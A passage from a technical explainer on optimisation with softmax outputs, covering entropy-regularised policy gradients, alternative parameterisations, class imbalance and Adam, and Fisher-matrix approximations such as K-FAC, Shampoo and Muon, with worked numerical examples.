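### Adding an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus of strength τ, the ordinary update for a bandit becomes

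θ ← θ + η H(π)(r − τ log π)

where H(π) is the Fisher matrix in the logits. Since log π equals θ minus a constant, and H(π) ignores constants, the vector τθ − r obeys a simple rule:

τθ_new − r = (I − ητH(π))(τθ − r)

The entries of this vector are all equal exactly when π = softmax(r/τ), the best policy for the new objective. The smallest relevant eigenvalue of H(π) is at least the smallest action probability. Mei and colleagues conclude that, for η up to 1/τ, each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most 1 − ητ min π(a). They also prove that no probability falls to zero during training, so convergence is linear. The natural gradient removes H(π) from the rule, leaving the faster factor 1 − ητ from the earlier section. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the linear rate of the ordinary method to a wider range of constant learning rates.

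The bonus fixes the slow finish better than the slow start. An action's gradient entry is still multiplied by π(a), and the bonus adds only τ log(1/π(a)) to its reward. With τ = 0.1 and a best action at probability 0.004, the bonus raises the action's edge over the average reward from 0.1 to about 0.65, so its probability rises several times faster. At a probability of one in a million, the bonus adds 1.4 to the reward, but the gradient entry is still multiplied by one in a million.

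In the three-action example with τ = 0.1, the biased final policy chooses the best action with probability 0.73 and the second-best with probability 0.27, for an expected reward of 0.973. Lowering τ reduces the reward lost to this bias, but it also makes the method less effective against the slowdown.

Mei and colleagues examine two ways to remove the bonus. The first is to train with it until the best action leads, then switch it off. Their bound on the length of the first stage grows as e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, and deciding when to switch requires knowing the reward gap. The second is to shrink τ in proportion to 1/log t. They could prove only partial results for this schedule, because the smallest probability then tends to zero and the argument above no longer holds.

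### Changing how parameters produce probabilities

An optimiser can leave the gradient alone if the parameters are better suited to it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues replace the softmax with the escort transform, which sets each probability in proportion to a power of its parameter's absolute value:

π(a) = |θ(a)|ᵐ / Σ |θ(b)|ᵐ

The gradient entry for action a now contains π(a)^(1 − 1/m) instead of π(a). With m = 2, a probability of 0.0001 shrinks the entry by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000. With m = 1 the factor disappears, and very large m brings back the behaviour of the softmax. For K actions and a learning rate proportional to ‖θ‖², they prove a shortfall of at most

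9K^(1/m) / (c^(2 − 2/m) t)

for m = 1 and for m of at least 2. This is still a 1/t rate, but c matters less than in the softmax bound of 5/(c²t).

For m = 2 the true behaviour is better than this bound. Substituting the gradient into the update gives

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) [1 + κ(r(a) − r̄)]²

where κ is twice the learning rate divided by ‖θ‖². If the learning rate keeps κ constant, as theirs does, the odds of the best action against every other action grow at each step by at least a fixed factor, so convergence is linear. For small κ, the path is the replicator equation, which is the natural gradient flow. The parameters are then proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, and in those coordinates equal distances correspond to equal KL lengths. This explains why, in a three-action test by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, m = 2 performed about as well as multiplicative weights.

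They found large gains in other tests too. With 10, 50 and 100 actions and random rewards, the escort version with m = 2 reached the best action quickly, while the softmax often stalled. In a four-room grid with one goal worth 1.0 and four worth 0.7, a small neural network with a softmax got stuck at the lesser goals even with exact gradients, but the escort version did not. They also trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to maximise the probability of naming the right digit. With small random batches, the softmax version again went through plateaus that the escort version with m = 4 avoided.

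When the label is certain, m = 2 restores linear convergence on cross-entropy, but the guarantee depends on the correct class's starting probability. The loss shrinks by a factor of e about every 26 steps if that probability is 0.1, and about every 2,006 steps if it is 0.001. As with the natural gradient, an improbable correct class makes the steps so large that a fixed learning rate has to be tiny to be safe.

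Asad, Babanezhad and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent*, keep the softmax and add the logit gradient directly to the probabilities:

π_new(a) = π(a) [1 + η(r(a) − r̄)]

They derive this update as mirror ascent in the space of logits, but it is also the natural gradient step in the probabilities. If rewards are between 0 and 1, any η up to 1 gives valid probabilities. From equal starting probabilities, the shortfall after T steps is at most (1 − 1/K)e^(−ηΔT/K), where Δ is the gap between the two best rewards. In the three-action example with η = 0.4, the update takes about 160 steps to raise the best action's probability to 0.99, compared with 155 for multiplicative weights.

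In problems with many states, the advantage A(s, a) replaces the reward difference, and η must be below 1 − γ. Asad and colleagues prove linear convergence there too, provided that a quantity C stays above zero. C is the smallest value, over all states and steps, of the currently best action's probability times its lead over the next-best action. They could not prove in general that C stays above zero, but checked it in experiments. The guaranteed rate can also be very slow. With γ = 0.99, η close to 0.01 and C = 0.01, halving the error could take about 700,000 steps.

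The practical advantage appears when the policy is a neural network. The method first computes the improved probabilities for the visited states, then trains the network to match them as in ordinary classification, without inverting a matrix. For log-linear policies, this matching problem is convex. On Atari video games, Asad and colleagues report better results than PPO and TRPO, two standard methods for training neural network policies.

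### Rare classes in classification

A classifier can be slow for a reason that has nothing to do with a saturated softmax. If a class makes up a small share of the data, it also contributes a small share of the average gradient. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a weighted quadratic. Class k has frequency f_k and its own parameter w_k, and the total loss is Σ f_k w_k²/2. After t steps of ordinary descent with learning rate α,

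w_k(t) = (1 − αf_k)ᵗ w_k(0)

The learning rate α must stay below 2/f₁, where f₁ is the highest class frequency, or the most common class diverges. In text, the kth most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k (Zipf's law). With α = 1/f₁, each step therefore removes a fraction 1/k of the error for that word, so the word of rank 10,000 needs about 6,900 steps to halve its error. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, those beyond rank 1,000 together make up about a third of the text, so their slow learning affects much of the data. By contrast, if two classes are split 99 to 1, neglecting the rare one affects only 1% of the data.

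Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, so the size of the update doesn't depend on f_k. Its early progress is equally fast for every class, but with a fixed step size it eventually oscillates around the minimum. Kunstner and colleagues use it as a simplified model of Adam.

They tested the explanation by measuring training loss separately for common and rare classes:

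- They trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on all groups.
- They added about 10,000 new classes with five images each to MNIST, so that half of the images belonged to rare classes. Ordinary descent made almost no progress on that half, and Adam learned both halves. On the original MNIST, both methods drove the loss to zero.
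- They cut ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to a subset with frequencies proportional to 1/k. Adam clearly beat stochastic gradient descent there, but the two performed similarly on a subset with equal frequencies.

The gap also appeared when every step used all the data, so sampling noise did not cause it. In a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, normalising the gradient helped less with rare classes than switching to sign descent. That fits the quadratic, since normalising scales the whole gradient by one factor, which cannot change how fast the classes are learned relative to each other. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved stochastic gradient descent.

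In the quadratic, Fisher scaling would remove f_k because the curvature is also f_k. In a linear softmax classifier, it does not do so at the start of training. Kunstner and colleagues show that the curvature is the same for every class when all weights are zero, and follows the class frequencies only once the model begins to assign examples to their correct classes. Sign descent does not depend on this match between curvature and frequency.

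### How far the explanation goes

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how the slowdown grows with vocabulary size. Their model predicts each word from the previous one and uses squared error so that the dynamics can be solved. Under Zipf's law with d words, ordinary descent needs a number of steps proportional to about d^(1 − ε) to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value. Sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs a number proportional to √d. For d = 32,000 and ε = 0.1, these are about 11,300 and 180 before constant factors. Results on real web text with 32,000 word fragments followed the predictions closely. If the frequency of the kth most common word falls faster than 1/k, ordinary descent no longer slows down as the vocabulary grows, and sign descent scales worse. *Provable Benefit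 of SignGD* (2025) extends the analysis to a softmax loss, where the classes are no longer independent.

Class imbalance only partly explains Adam's advantage. Kunstner and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent learns imbalanced classes quickly if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, because each example is then learned separately. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) reports a clear gap with a vocabulary of only five symbols of nearly equal frequency, and another on a regression task, which has no classes. On ImageNet with imbalanced classes, modernising the network and capping the length of the gradient removed about 93% of the gap. Since the classes were still imbalanced, the effect of imbalance must depend heavily on the network and the training recipe.

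Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, equalises the size of the update across directions instead of across individual weights. It writes the gradient matrix as a sum of perpendicular components, UΣVᵀ, and replaces every nonzero singular value in Σ with 1. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon all learned the frequently seen people almost perfectly. On the rarely seen people, Muon did best, followed by Adam and then stochastic gradient descent.

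Wang and colleagues explain the result with a one-layer softmax model that stores K facts. If the vectors that represent the facts are perpendicular, each fact contributes its own component to the first gradient, with a strength close to the fact's frequency. Muon sets every strength to 1, which removes the effect of frequency. Suppose a fifth of 10,000 facts make up 80% of the data. If one step of ordinary gradient descent is large enough to bring the best-learned fact to a probability of 0.9, the worst-learned fact has a probability on the order of 0.0002. After one step of Muon, both are close to 0.9. Sign descent can match Muon or do much worse, depending on which coordinates encode the facts.

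The standard implementation of Muon uses Adam to train the softmax layer's weights, so Muon's benefit for rare facts must come from the layers inside the network. That benefit may be partly temporary. In a linear model with squared error, *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that Muon gives a much lower loss on the worst class early in training, but that all the methods eventually reach the same solution.

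### Basis and scaling

The dependence of sign descent on coordinates points to a general question. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, split a preconditioner into a basis and a scaling:

P = U D Uᵀ

Uᵀ rotates the gradient into a chosen set of perpendicular directions, the diagonal matrix D rescales each component, and U rotates the result back. Adam uses the original parameter axes as its directions and divides each component by its typical size. The Gauss-Newton method, which is the same as natural gradient descent for a softmax with cross-entropy, uses the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix and divides each component by the curvature in that direction.

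A bad basis can make curvature scaling useless. Liu and colleagues construct a regression problem with 200 parameters, in which the first 100 inputs are perfectly correlated and the other 100 are independent. Every parameter has a curvature of 1 on its own, so dividing by these values leaves plain gradient descent unchanged. But the first group has a curvature of 100 when its parameters move together, which limits the learning rate to 0.02, while the second group could use a rate of up to 2. With full batches, Adam-style scaling adjusts to both limits. It divides by the current gradient, so its effective learning rate in each group rises as the gradient shrinks, until it reaches the largest stable value. Halving the learning rate at each step after that gives fast convergence.

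This advantage depends on large batches. With one example per step, noise dominates the size of the gradient, and Adam-style scaling acts like dividing by the square root of the curvature. For linear regression in the right basis, Liu and colleagues' bound then favours dividing by the curvature itself.

In their most surprising example, Gauss-Newton performs worse even with exact gradients and the right basis. There are d inputs with different frequencies, each with its own parameter θᵢ and two possible labels. The model gives the first label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θᵢ²)), which is a two-class softmax with logits θᵢ² and 0. The true probabilities lie between 0.6 and 0.8, so the best parameters are finite. Since each parameter affects only one input, the original coordinate axes are already eigenvectors of the curvature matrix.

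All parameters start at 1/√d. The gradient is proportional to θᵢ and the curvature to θᵢ², so the Gauss-Newton step is proportional to 1/θᵢ. With d = 2,048 and a true probability of 0.7, a full step moves the parameter from 0.02 to about 18, far past the target of 0.92. The softmax is then saturated and its curvature is almost zero, which makes the next step extremely large.

There are two ways to prevent this. One is a learning rate of order 1/√d, but if the rate can never rise again, progress near the optimum is equally slow. The other is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature, but a constant large enough to limit updates for the most common input at the start is much larger than the curvature of the rarest input at the end. If the most common input is d^(1/2 + δ) times as frequent as the rarest, with δ between 0 and 1/2, Liu and colleagues prove that Gauss-Newton needs at least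 about d^δ log(1/ε) steps to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors in d. Adam-style scaling reduces to sign descent and, if its step size halves at regular intervals, needs about log(1/ε) steps for any d.

The theorem assumes this particular starting point, constant damping and a learning rate that never increases. It therefore excludes two methods: the common practice of gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training, and a line search, which tries several step lengths at each update and keeps the best. Near the optimum, Gauss-Newton with a learning rate close to 1 would converge very quickly, and a line search could find that rate. The slowdown in this example thus comes from poor step-size control rather than from the natural gradient's direction.

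Liu and colleagues confirmed the ranking in a simulation with 2,048 parameters. Adam-style scaling also performed best with full batches on a small transformer trained to select one item from a sequence. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Adam-style scaling closely matched dividing by the square root of the curvature when batches were small. Those image experiments used squared error, so they are only indirect evidence about softmax training.

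### Replacing the softmax with a tree

The softmax has a dense Fisher matrix because raising one logit lowers every other probability. *Beyond Softmax* (Manenti and Alippi, 2026) replaces the softmax with catnat, a function that reaches each outcome through a series of two-way choices. With four outcomes, one score sets the probabilities of choosing the first pair or the second, and two more scores set the probabilities within each pair. An outcome's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that lead to it.

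The Fisher matrix for these scores is diagonal. If a(s) is the probability of going left at a node with score s, and P is the probability of reaching that node, the node's entry is

P · a′(s)² / [a(s)(1 − a(s))]

With the usual logistic function for a(s), this entry equals P a(1 − a), which still approaches zero as the choice becomes nearly certain. Manenti and Alippi therefore use a sine curve, a(s) = [1 + sin(s/2)]/2 for s between −π and π, which makes the entry equal to P/4.

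For two outcomes, P is 1 and the Fisher matrix is constant, so ordinary gradient descent follows the same path as natural gradient descent at a quarter of the speed. In the earlier problem with rewards of 1 and 0, raising the probability of the better action from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 28 units of time with the sine curve, compared with 506 for the softmax. The sine curve and the logistic function have the same slope at zero. The more important gain is that the time grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p, where p is the better action's starting probability.

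Larger trees remove only part of the slowdown. If the policy enters one branch with probability 0.001, the entries inside that branch are at most 0.00025, and the policy learns slowly which of the branch's outcomes is better. The sine curve also adds a risk, because beyond −π and π the probability is exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient is zero. A step that is too large can therefore set a branch's probability to 0, and later gradients cannot raise it.

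Manenti and Alippi tested catnat in networks that make discrete choices internally or as actions. It consistently had higher test performance than the softmax in learning the structure of graphs, in variational autoencoders (networks that learn compressed descriptions of data) and in reinforcement learning. However, the Fisher matrix is diagonal only for the scores that enter the tree, and is still dense for the weights of the network that produces those scores.

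## How is the Fisher matrix approximated in a deep network, and what is lost?

A deep network's Fisher matrix is far too large to store or invert, so practical methods replace it with a few small matrices per layer. K-FAC, the most direct replacement, assumes that a layer's inputs are unrelated to how certain the network's predictions are. It therefore loses most of the separate correction that each example gets in a free-standing softmax. Newer optimisers such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are even further from the natural gradient. In several experiments, K-FAC has trained networks faster than the exact natural gradient, so its success may have little to do with the Fisher matrix.

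### The Fisher matrix of a network

For one input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The chain rule turns the logit gradient of log p(y), which is e_y − p, into the weight gradient Jᵀ(e_y − p). Averaging the outer product of this vector with itself, over labels drawn from the model, gives JᵀH(p)J, where H(p) is the Fisher matrix in the logits. The network's Fisher matrix is the average over inputs:

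F = E[JᵀH(p)J]

The same matrix appears in the curvature of the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy for one example is Jᵀ(p − q), where q is the target distribution, and differentiating it again gives the Hessian:

JᵀH(p)J + Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) ∇²zₖ

The first term is what remains if the logits are linear in the weights, and its average over inputs is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix omits the second term, which contains the network's curvature, ∇²zₖ. Because H(p) does not depend on the label, the Gauss-Newton matrix is the same whether labels come from the data or from the model, and it equals F.

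*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the term that F omits from the Hessian by the size of the errors p − q, so F approaches the Hessian as the model fits the data. When labels are certain, however, F shrinks too, and the omitted term can remain as large as F. For example, if a two-class model gives the correct class probability 0.999, the errors and the entries of H(p) are all about 0.001 in magnitude.

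### One matrix for every example

If each example's logits could change independently, the natural gradient step would change them by −H(p)⁺(p − q). In a network, all examples share one weight change d, which changes each example's logits by Jd. The natural gradient step is the d that minimises ½dᵀFd + gᵀd, where g is the average gradient. Completing the square shows that this d is the least-squares fit of the logit changes Jd to the examples' independent changes, with each example's mismatch weighted by its H(p).

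Suppose two examples share a single weight that adds the same amount to the log-odds of the correct class. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on the first example and 0.001 on the second. On their own, the examples would call for natural steps of 2 and 1,000 at a learning rate of 1. The shared step is

(0.5 + 0.999) / (0.25 + 0.001) ≈ 6.0

The undecided example has about 250 times the weight of the badly wrong one, because each weight is p(1 − p). After the step, the probability of the correct class is 0.997 on the undecided example and 0.28 on the badly wrong one. If there were 99 undecided examples and one badly wrong one, the step would be about 2.0, and the probability of the correct class on the badly wrong example would rise only to about 0.008.

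Sharing weights across examples therefore removes much of the natural gradient's extra correction for improbable answers, along with much of its instability. A network with more weights can correct examples more independently. The full correction returns only if the network can change every example's logits independently, as in the very wide networks discussed earlier.

### K-FAC

Even the exact shared matrix is too large to store in practice. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights, so its block of the Fisher matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries, which would take up 4.4 terabytes at four bytes each. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) approximates this block using two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, which have 2.1 million entries in total.

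The derivation starts from the gradient for one example. Suppose the layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W, and let b be the vector of derivatives of log p(y) with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, in proportion to aⱼ, so the derivative with respect to that weight is bᵢaⱼ, and the layer's gradient is the outer product baᵀ.

The Fisher entry for two weights is the average product of their derivatives, which has four factors. K-FAC assumes that the products of inputs are statistically independent of the products of output derivatives, and splits the average in two:

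E[aⱼaₗ bᵢbₖ] ≈ E[aⱼaₗ] E[bᵢbₖ]

With A = E[aaᵀ] and B = E[bbᵀ], the layer's block becomes A ⊗ B. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, a large matrix made by replacing every entry of A with that entry times B. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so there is no need to build the large matrix. If M is the gradient of the loss written as a matrix of the same shape as W, the preconditioned gradient is

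B⁻¹MA⁻¹

Inverting a square matrix takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of its number of rows. For this layer, inverting the full block takes about 10¹⁸ operations, while inverting the two small matrices takes about 2 × 10⁹ in total.

The simpler version of K-FAC also ignores all entries that link different layers. Martens and Grosse's other version keeps the links between neighbouring layers in the inverse, where they found most of the remaining structure.

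Computing A requires only the layer's inputs. To estimate B, the program draws a label from the model's softmax for each input and runs the backward pass again as if that label were correct. Martens and Grosse found that one such pass per batch was enough. They keep running averages of A and B, so the estimates use data from more than one batch. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists uses of the same matrices outside training, such as tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data and deciding which weights to remove.

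The independence assumption causes the largest errors where the model's confidence varies between inputs. Suppose one weight feeds the log-odds and there are two inputs. For the first input, the activity a is 3 and the model gives one answer a probability near 1, so b² averages almost 0. For the second, a is 1 and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so b² averages 0.25. The exact Fisher entry is (9 × 0 + 1 × 0.25)/2 = 0.125. K-FAC multiplies the average a², 5, by the average b², 0.125, and gets 0.625. It overestimates the curvature fivefold, so its step is a fifth of the right length. If the probabilities were swapped between the two inputs, the exact entry would be 1.125, and K-FAC's step would be 1.8 times the right length.

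In the softmax output layer, b = e_y − p, so the exact block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ H(p), while K-FAC averages aaᵀ and H(p) separately. H(p), which adapts each update to the current probabilities, therefore enters K-FAC only as an average over all inputs.

Martens and Grosse call the assumption a major approximation that is unlikely to hold exactly in any realistic setting. They found that the approximation still reproduced the coarse structure of the exact Fisher matrix in a small digit classifier.

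### Damping and step length

In directions where the model's probabilities hardly change, inverting the Fisher matrix means dividing the gradient by curvatures close to zero. Damping adds a constant λ to every curvature before the inversion. With λ = 0.01, this makes little difference in a direction with a curvature of 1, but in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 it reduces the factor multiplying the gradient from 10,000 to about 99. For a two-class softmax with a correct-class probability of 0.001, a damping of 0.1 cuts the step in the log-odds from 1,000 to about 10. As λ grows, the update approaches the ordinary gradient divided by λ.

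Damping creates a difficulty for K-FAC. As *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) points out, adding a multiple of the identity to A ⊗ B breaks the Kronecker structure that makes the inverse cheap. Martens and Grosse therefore damp the two factors separately:

(A + π√λ I) ⊗ (B + (√λ/π) I)

The method sets π² to the average eigenvalue of A divided by that of B. Multiplying out the damped factors gives the intended A ⊗ B + λI plus two extra terms, which can be much larger than λ. Suppose the average eigenvalues of A and B are 1 and 0.01, and λ is 0.0001. Then π is 10, and the method adds 0.1 to each eigenvalue of A and 0.001 to each eigenvalue of B. In a direction where A has eigenvalue 1 and B has eigenvalue 0, the intended damped curvature is 0.0001, but the factored version gives 0.0011, eleven times as much.

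Martens and Grosse found that this shortcut often worked better than correct damping, for reasons they called somewhat mysterious. The puzzle later became central to the dispute over why K-FAC works.

K-FAC also needs a limit on the length of its steps. For a proposed step Δ, Martens and Grosse compute the multiple of Δ that minimises a quadratic model of the loss based on the exact Fisher matrix:

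α = −gᵀΔ / [Δᵀ(F + λI)Δ]

This requires only the product of F with one vector, which a program can compute without forming F. In one test, the original proposal lowered the loss only with very strong damping, while the rescaled one made good progress with much weaker damping.

The original method also adjusts λ during training. Every five steps, it computes the ratio of the actual fall in the loss to the fall predicted by the quadratic model. It lowers λ by about 23% if the ratio is above 3/4 and raises it by about 29% if the ratio is below 1/4. Martens treats such safeguards as part of any workable natural gradient method, because the quadratic model is accurate only near the current weights.

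### The empirical Fisher

Many programs skip the labels drawn from the model and use the observed labels instead. The result is the empirical Fisher:

F̃ = average of ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ over the training examples, with y the observed label

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher is not a sample estimate of F, because its labels come from the training data rather than the model's predicted distribution. For a single softmax, using it in place of F can have the reverse of the intended effect. Suppose there are two classes, the label is known with certainty, and the model gives the correct class probability p. The gradient in the log-odds is then −(1 − p), the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p) and the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)².

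| Probability of the correct class | Natural step, 1/p | Empirical Fisher step, 1/(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 1,000 |

Descent with the empirical Fisher takes its largest steps when the model is already right. Kunstner and colleagues identify this as part of a general problem. Because the empirical Fisher is made of squared gradients, dividing the gradient by it produces steps roughly inversely proportional to the gradient.

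Their simplest counterexample is fitting a line by least squares, where the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian and never changes. The empirical Fisher weights each data point by its squared error, so it distorts the direction of the step while the fit is poor and approaches zero as the fit becomes perfect. In their illustration, its updates were worse than those of ordinary gradient descent.

Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher is sure to agree with the Fisher near the optimum, a common defence of using it, only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data relative to its size. In logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax classification, they built cases where the empirical Fisher approximated the Fisher badly even at the optimum and with many examples. Those models classified at least 85% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for the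 model whose assumptions held, so high accuracy does not show that the approximation is good.

In experiments that used the Fisher and the empirical Fisher as preconditioners on small real datasets, the empirical Fisher worked well on one classification task. On another, its steps pointed in the right direction, but their lengths led to poor progress. On a regression task, its steps sometimes pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient.

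Methods based on the empirical Fisher can still work, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest this may be because they adapt to gradient noise. For gradients from single examples, the empirical Fisher equals the covariance of the gradient noise plus the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. Dividing the gradient by this matrix shrinks steps in noisy directions, which may help even if the matrix approximates the curvature poorly. Saving computation is a weak reason to use the empirical Fisher in place of F, because drawing one label per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation.

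Adam divides by the square root of the squared gradients. For the softmax in the table, this gives a step of 1 for any value of p. The square root removes the inverse scaling, but Kunstner and colleagues note that it takes the method further from the natural gradient.

### Shampoo, SOAP, KL-Shampoo and Muon

Like K-FAC, several recent optimisers use small matrices, but they build these matrices from the gradient itself, and so from the observed labels. Let M be the m × n gradient of a layer on one batch. The definitions below follow *Purifying Shampoo* (Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues, 2025) and *Pro-KLShampoo* (Sun and Wei, 2026). Averages are over recent steps.

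| Method | What it keeps | Direction of the update |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | A = average of aaᵀ, B = average of bbᵀ | B⁻¹MA⁻¹ |
| Shampoo | L = average of MMᵀ, R = average of MᵀM | L^(−1/4) M R^(−1/4) |
| SOAP | Eigenvectors of L and R, and average squares of the rotated gradient | Adam's update in the rotated coordinates |
| KL-Shampoo | L = average of MR⁻¹Mᵀ/n, R = average of MᵀL⁻¹M/m | L^(−1/2) M R^(−1/2) |
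| Muon | Average of M | UVᵀ, where the average of M is UΣVᵀ |

Shampoo approximates a version of Adam that keeps the average product of every pair of gradient entries, rather than only the average squares. Unlike the natural gradient, it uses observed labels, averages the gradient over a batch before multiplying its entries together, and takes the square root of the resulting matrix before inverting it.

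Batch size matters because the average product of gradient entries is the noise covariance divided by the batch size, plus the outer product of the mean gradient with itself. Only the first term can resemble the Fisher matrix F, and the second term dominates when batches are large. With small batches, near the optimum of a model that fits the data, the noise covariance is close to F, and Shampoo roughly divides the gradient by the square root of F. *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) writes natural gradient descent with a general exponent in place of −1, and Shampoo's exponent would be −1/2. If two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, the natural gradient enlarges the second direction 10,000 times as much as the first, while dividing by the square root enlarges it 100 times as much.

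Shampoo also needs a correction for the length of its steps. If all entries of a layer's gradient are independent with the same variance, Shampoo's update is smaller than Adam's by a factor of (mn)^(1/4) for an m by n layer. This factor is 32 for a 1,024 by 1,024 layer and 8 for a 64 by 64 layer, so a single learning rate can't suit both. The usual remedy, grafting, keeps Shampoo's direction for each layer but rescales the update to the length of Adam's update. In image classification tests by Eschenhagen and colleagues, when Shampoo refreshed its matrices every 100 steps, it did worse than Adam without grafting at every setting they tried.

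SOAP avoids grafting by separating the eigenvectors from the scaling. It rotates the gradient into the eigenbasis of L and R, runs Adam there and rotates the result back, so the scaling is updated at every step even when the eigenvectors are out of date. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) had earlier applied the same idea to K-FAC and reported faster optimisation.

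The "KL" in KL-Shampoo refers to the KL divergence that the method minimises between two normal distributions over gradients, one with the observed second moments and one with the Kronecker form L ⊗ R. This divergence does not measure how far a step moves the model's predictions, so minimising it does not bring the method closer to the natural gradient. KL-Shampoo improves on Shampoo by fitting the two factors better, since each is estimated using the other, and it no longer needs grafting.

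Muon keeps no second-moment matrices. Its update is the direction of steepest descent when the length of a step is defined as the largest factor by which it can stretch any input vector to the layer. This length depends only on the change in the weights, not on the softmax probabilities.

Muon and Shampoo are still closely related. If Shampoo computed L and R from the current gradient M = UΣVᵀ alone, each factor would cancel a factor of Σ^(1/2) and the update would be exactly UVᵀ. Sun and Wei derive a similar link between Muon and KL-Shampoo, whose correction on one side has the same form as Muon's but uses a running average instead of the current gradient.

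Under favourable conditions, Shampoo, SOAP and KL-Shampoo approximately multiply the gradient by the inverse square root of the Fisher matrix, whereas the natural gradient uses the full inverse. Muon is steepest descent with a different measure of length. So none of these methods approximates the natural gradient in the sense that K-FAC does.

The output layer, which contains the softmax weights, is often treated differently from the other layers. Muon's standard implementation trains it with Adam. The formulas for K-FAC, Shampoo and KL-Shampoo still apply to this layer, and with ten classes one of the factors is only ten by ten. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that factor has 2.5 billion entries, which take up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. This is a good reason to drop that factor in a language model or train the whole layer with Adam,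 and readers can't tell which was done from the optimiser's name alone.

### Reusing old matrices

Inverting even the small matrices at every step takes a lot of computation, so most implementations recompute the inverses or eigenvectors only every 10 to several hundred steps and reuse them in between. The statistics keep changing during that time, so the preconditioner becomes outdated.

Nam and Ahn (2026), in *FOAM*, bound the resulting error for Shampoo. If β is the share of the old running average kept at each step, f the number of steps between refreshes and ε the damping, the bound for the variant with square roots is proportional to

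(1 − βᶠ) / ε^1.5

With β = 0.999, refreshing every 100 steps instead of every 10 makes the bound about 9.6 times larger. Raising the damping 4.5-fold would offset this increase, but stronger damping hides more of the curvature. FOAM estimates the error during training and adjusts the damping and refresh frequency together. In Nam and Ahn's experiments, FOAM took less time than standard Shampoo. Their bound on the error's effect on training assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

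Eschenhagen and colleagues also refresh adaptively, recomputing a matrix's eigenvectors once their error passes a threshold. In both approaches, the refresh frequency depends on a measure of how outdated the matrices are.

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) show in *A Refresh Interval Does Not Fully Specify a Refresh Schedule* that the timing of refreshes matters even when their number is fixed. They trained language models of 64 million to 929 million parameters with Mousse, a version of Muon with added Kronecker factors. Their main experiment compared two 591-step runs with four refreshes each. Both refreshed at steps 1 and 561, but one placed the middle refreshes at steps 211 and 291, and the other at 301 and 381.

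On general web text, the later schedule gave a lower loss than the earlier one at low learning rates but a higher loss at high rates, with the switch at about 0.017 for a model of 350 million parameters. At the best learning rate, the losses differed by only 0.009, but that is about 15% of the gain from doubling the model's size. A score based on how far the matrices had drifted predicted the same winner at every learning rate. On computer code, medical papers and scientific preprints, the earlier schedule gave the lower loss at every rate tested.

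Evenly spaced refreshes beat both schedules on most of the text collections, so even spacing is a sensible default. The runs were very short, with less than one token of training text per parameter, and they used only four refreshes, far fewer than Mousse normally uses. With 59 refreshes, timing still affected the loss, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the preference again reversed. In runs eight times as long, the later schedule won or tied at every rate tested.

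### The dispute over why K-FAC works

Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, found that K-FAC works better than the exact natural gradient. This suggests that K-FAC does not owe its performance to approximating the natural gradient, since the exact version should then work at least as well. The exact natural gradient can be computed for this comparison because a Fisher matrix computed from D examples, with one label drawn for each, has rank at most D. A standard matrix identity then reduces the problem to inverting a D by D matrix, however many weights the network has.

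On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower than the natural gradient computed from each batch. Benzing then removed the possible explanations one at a time:

- K-FAC's running averages use more data. It still won when both methods estimated the matrix from the same batch.
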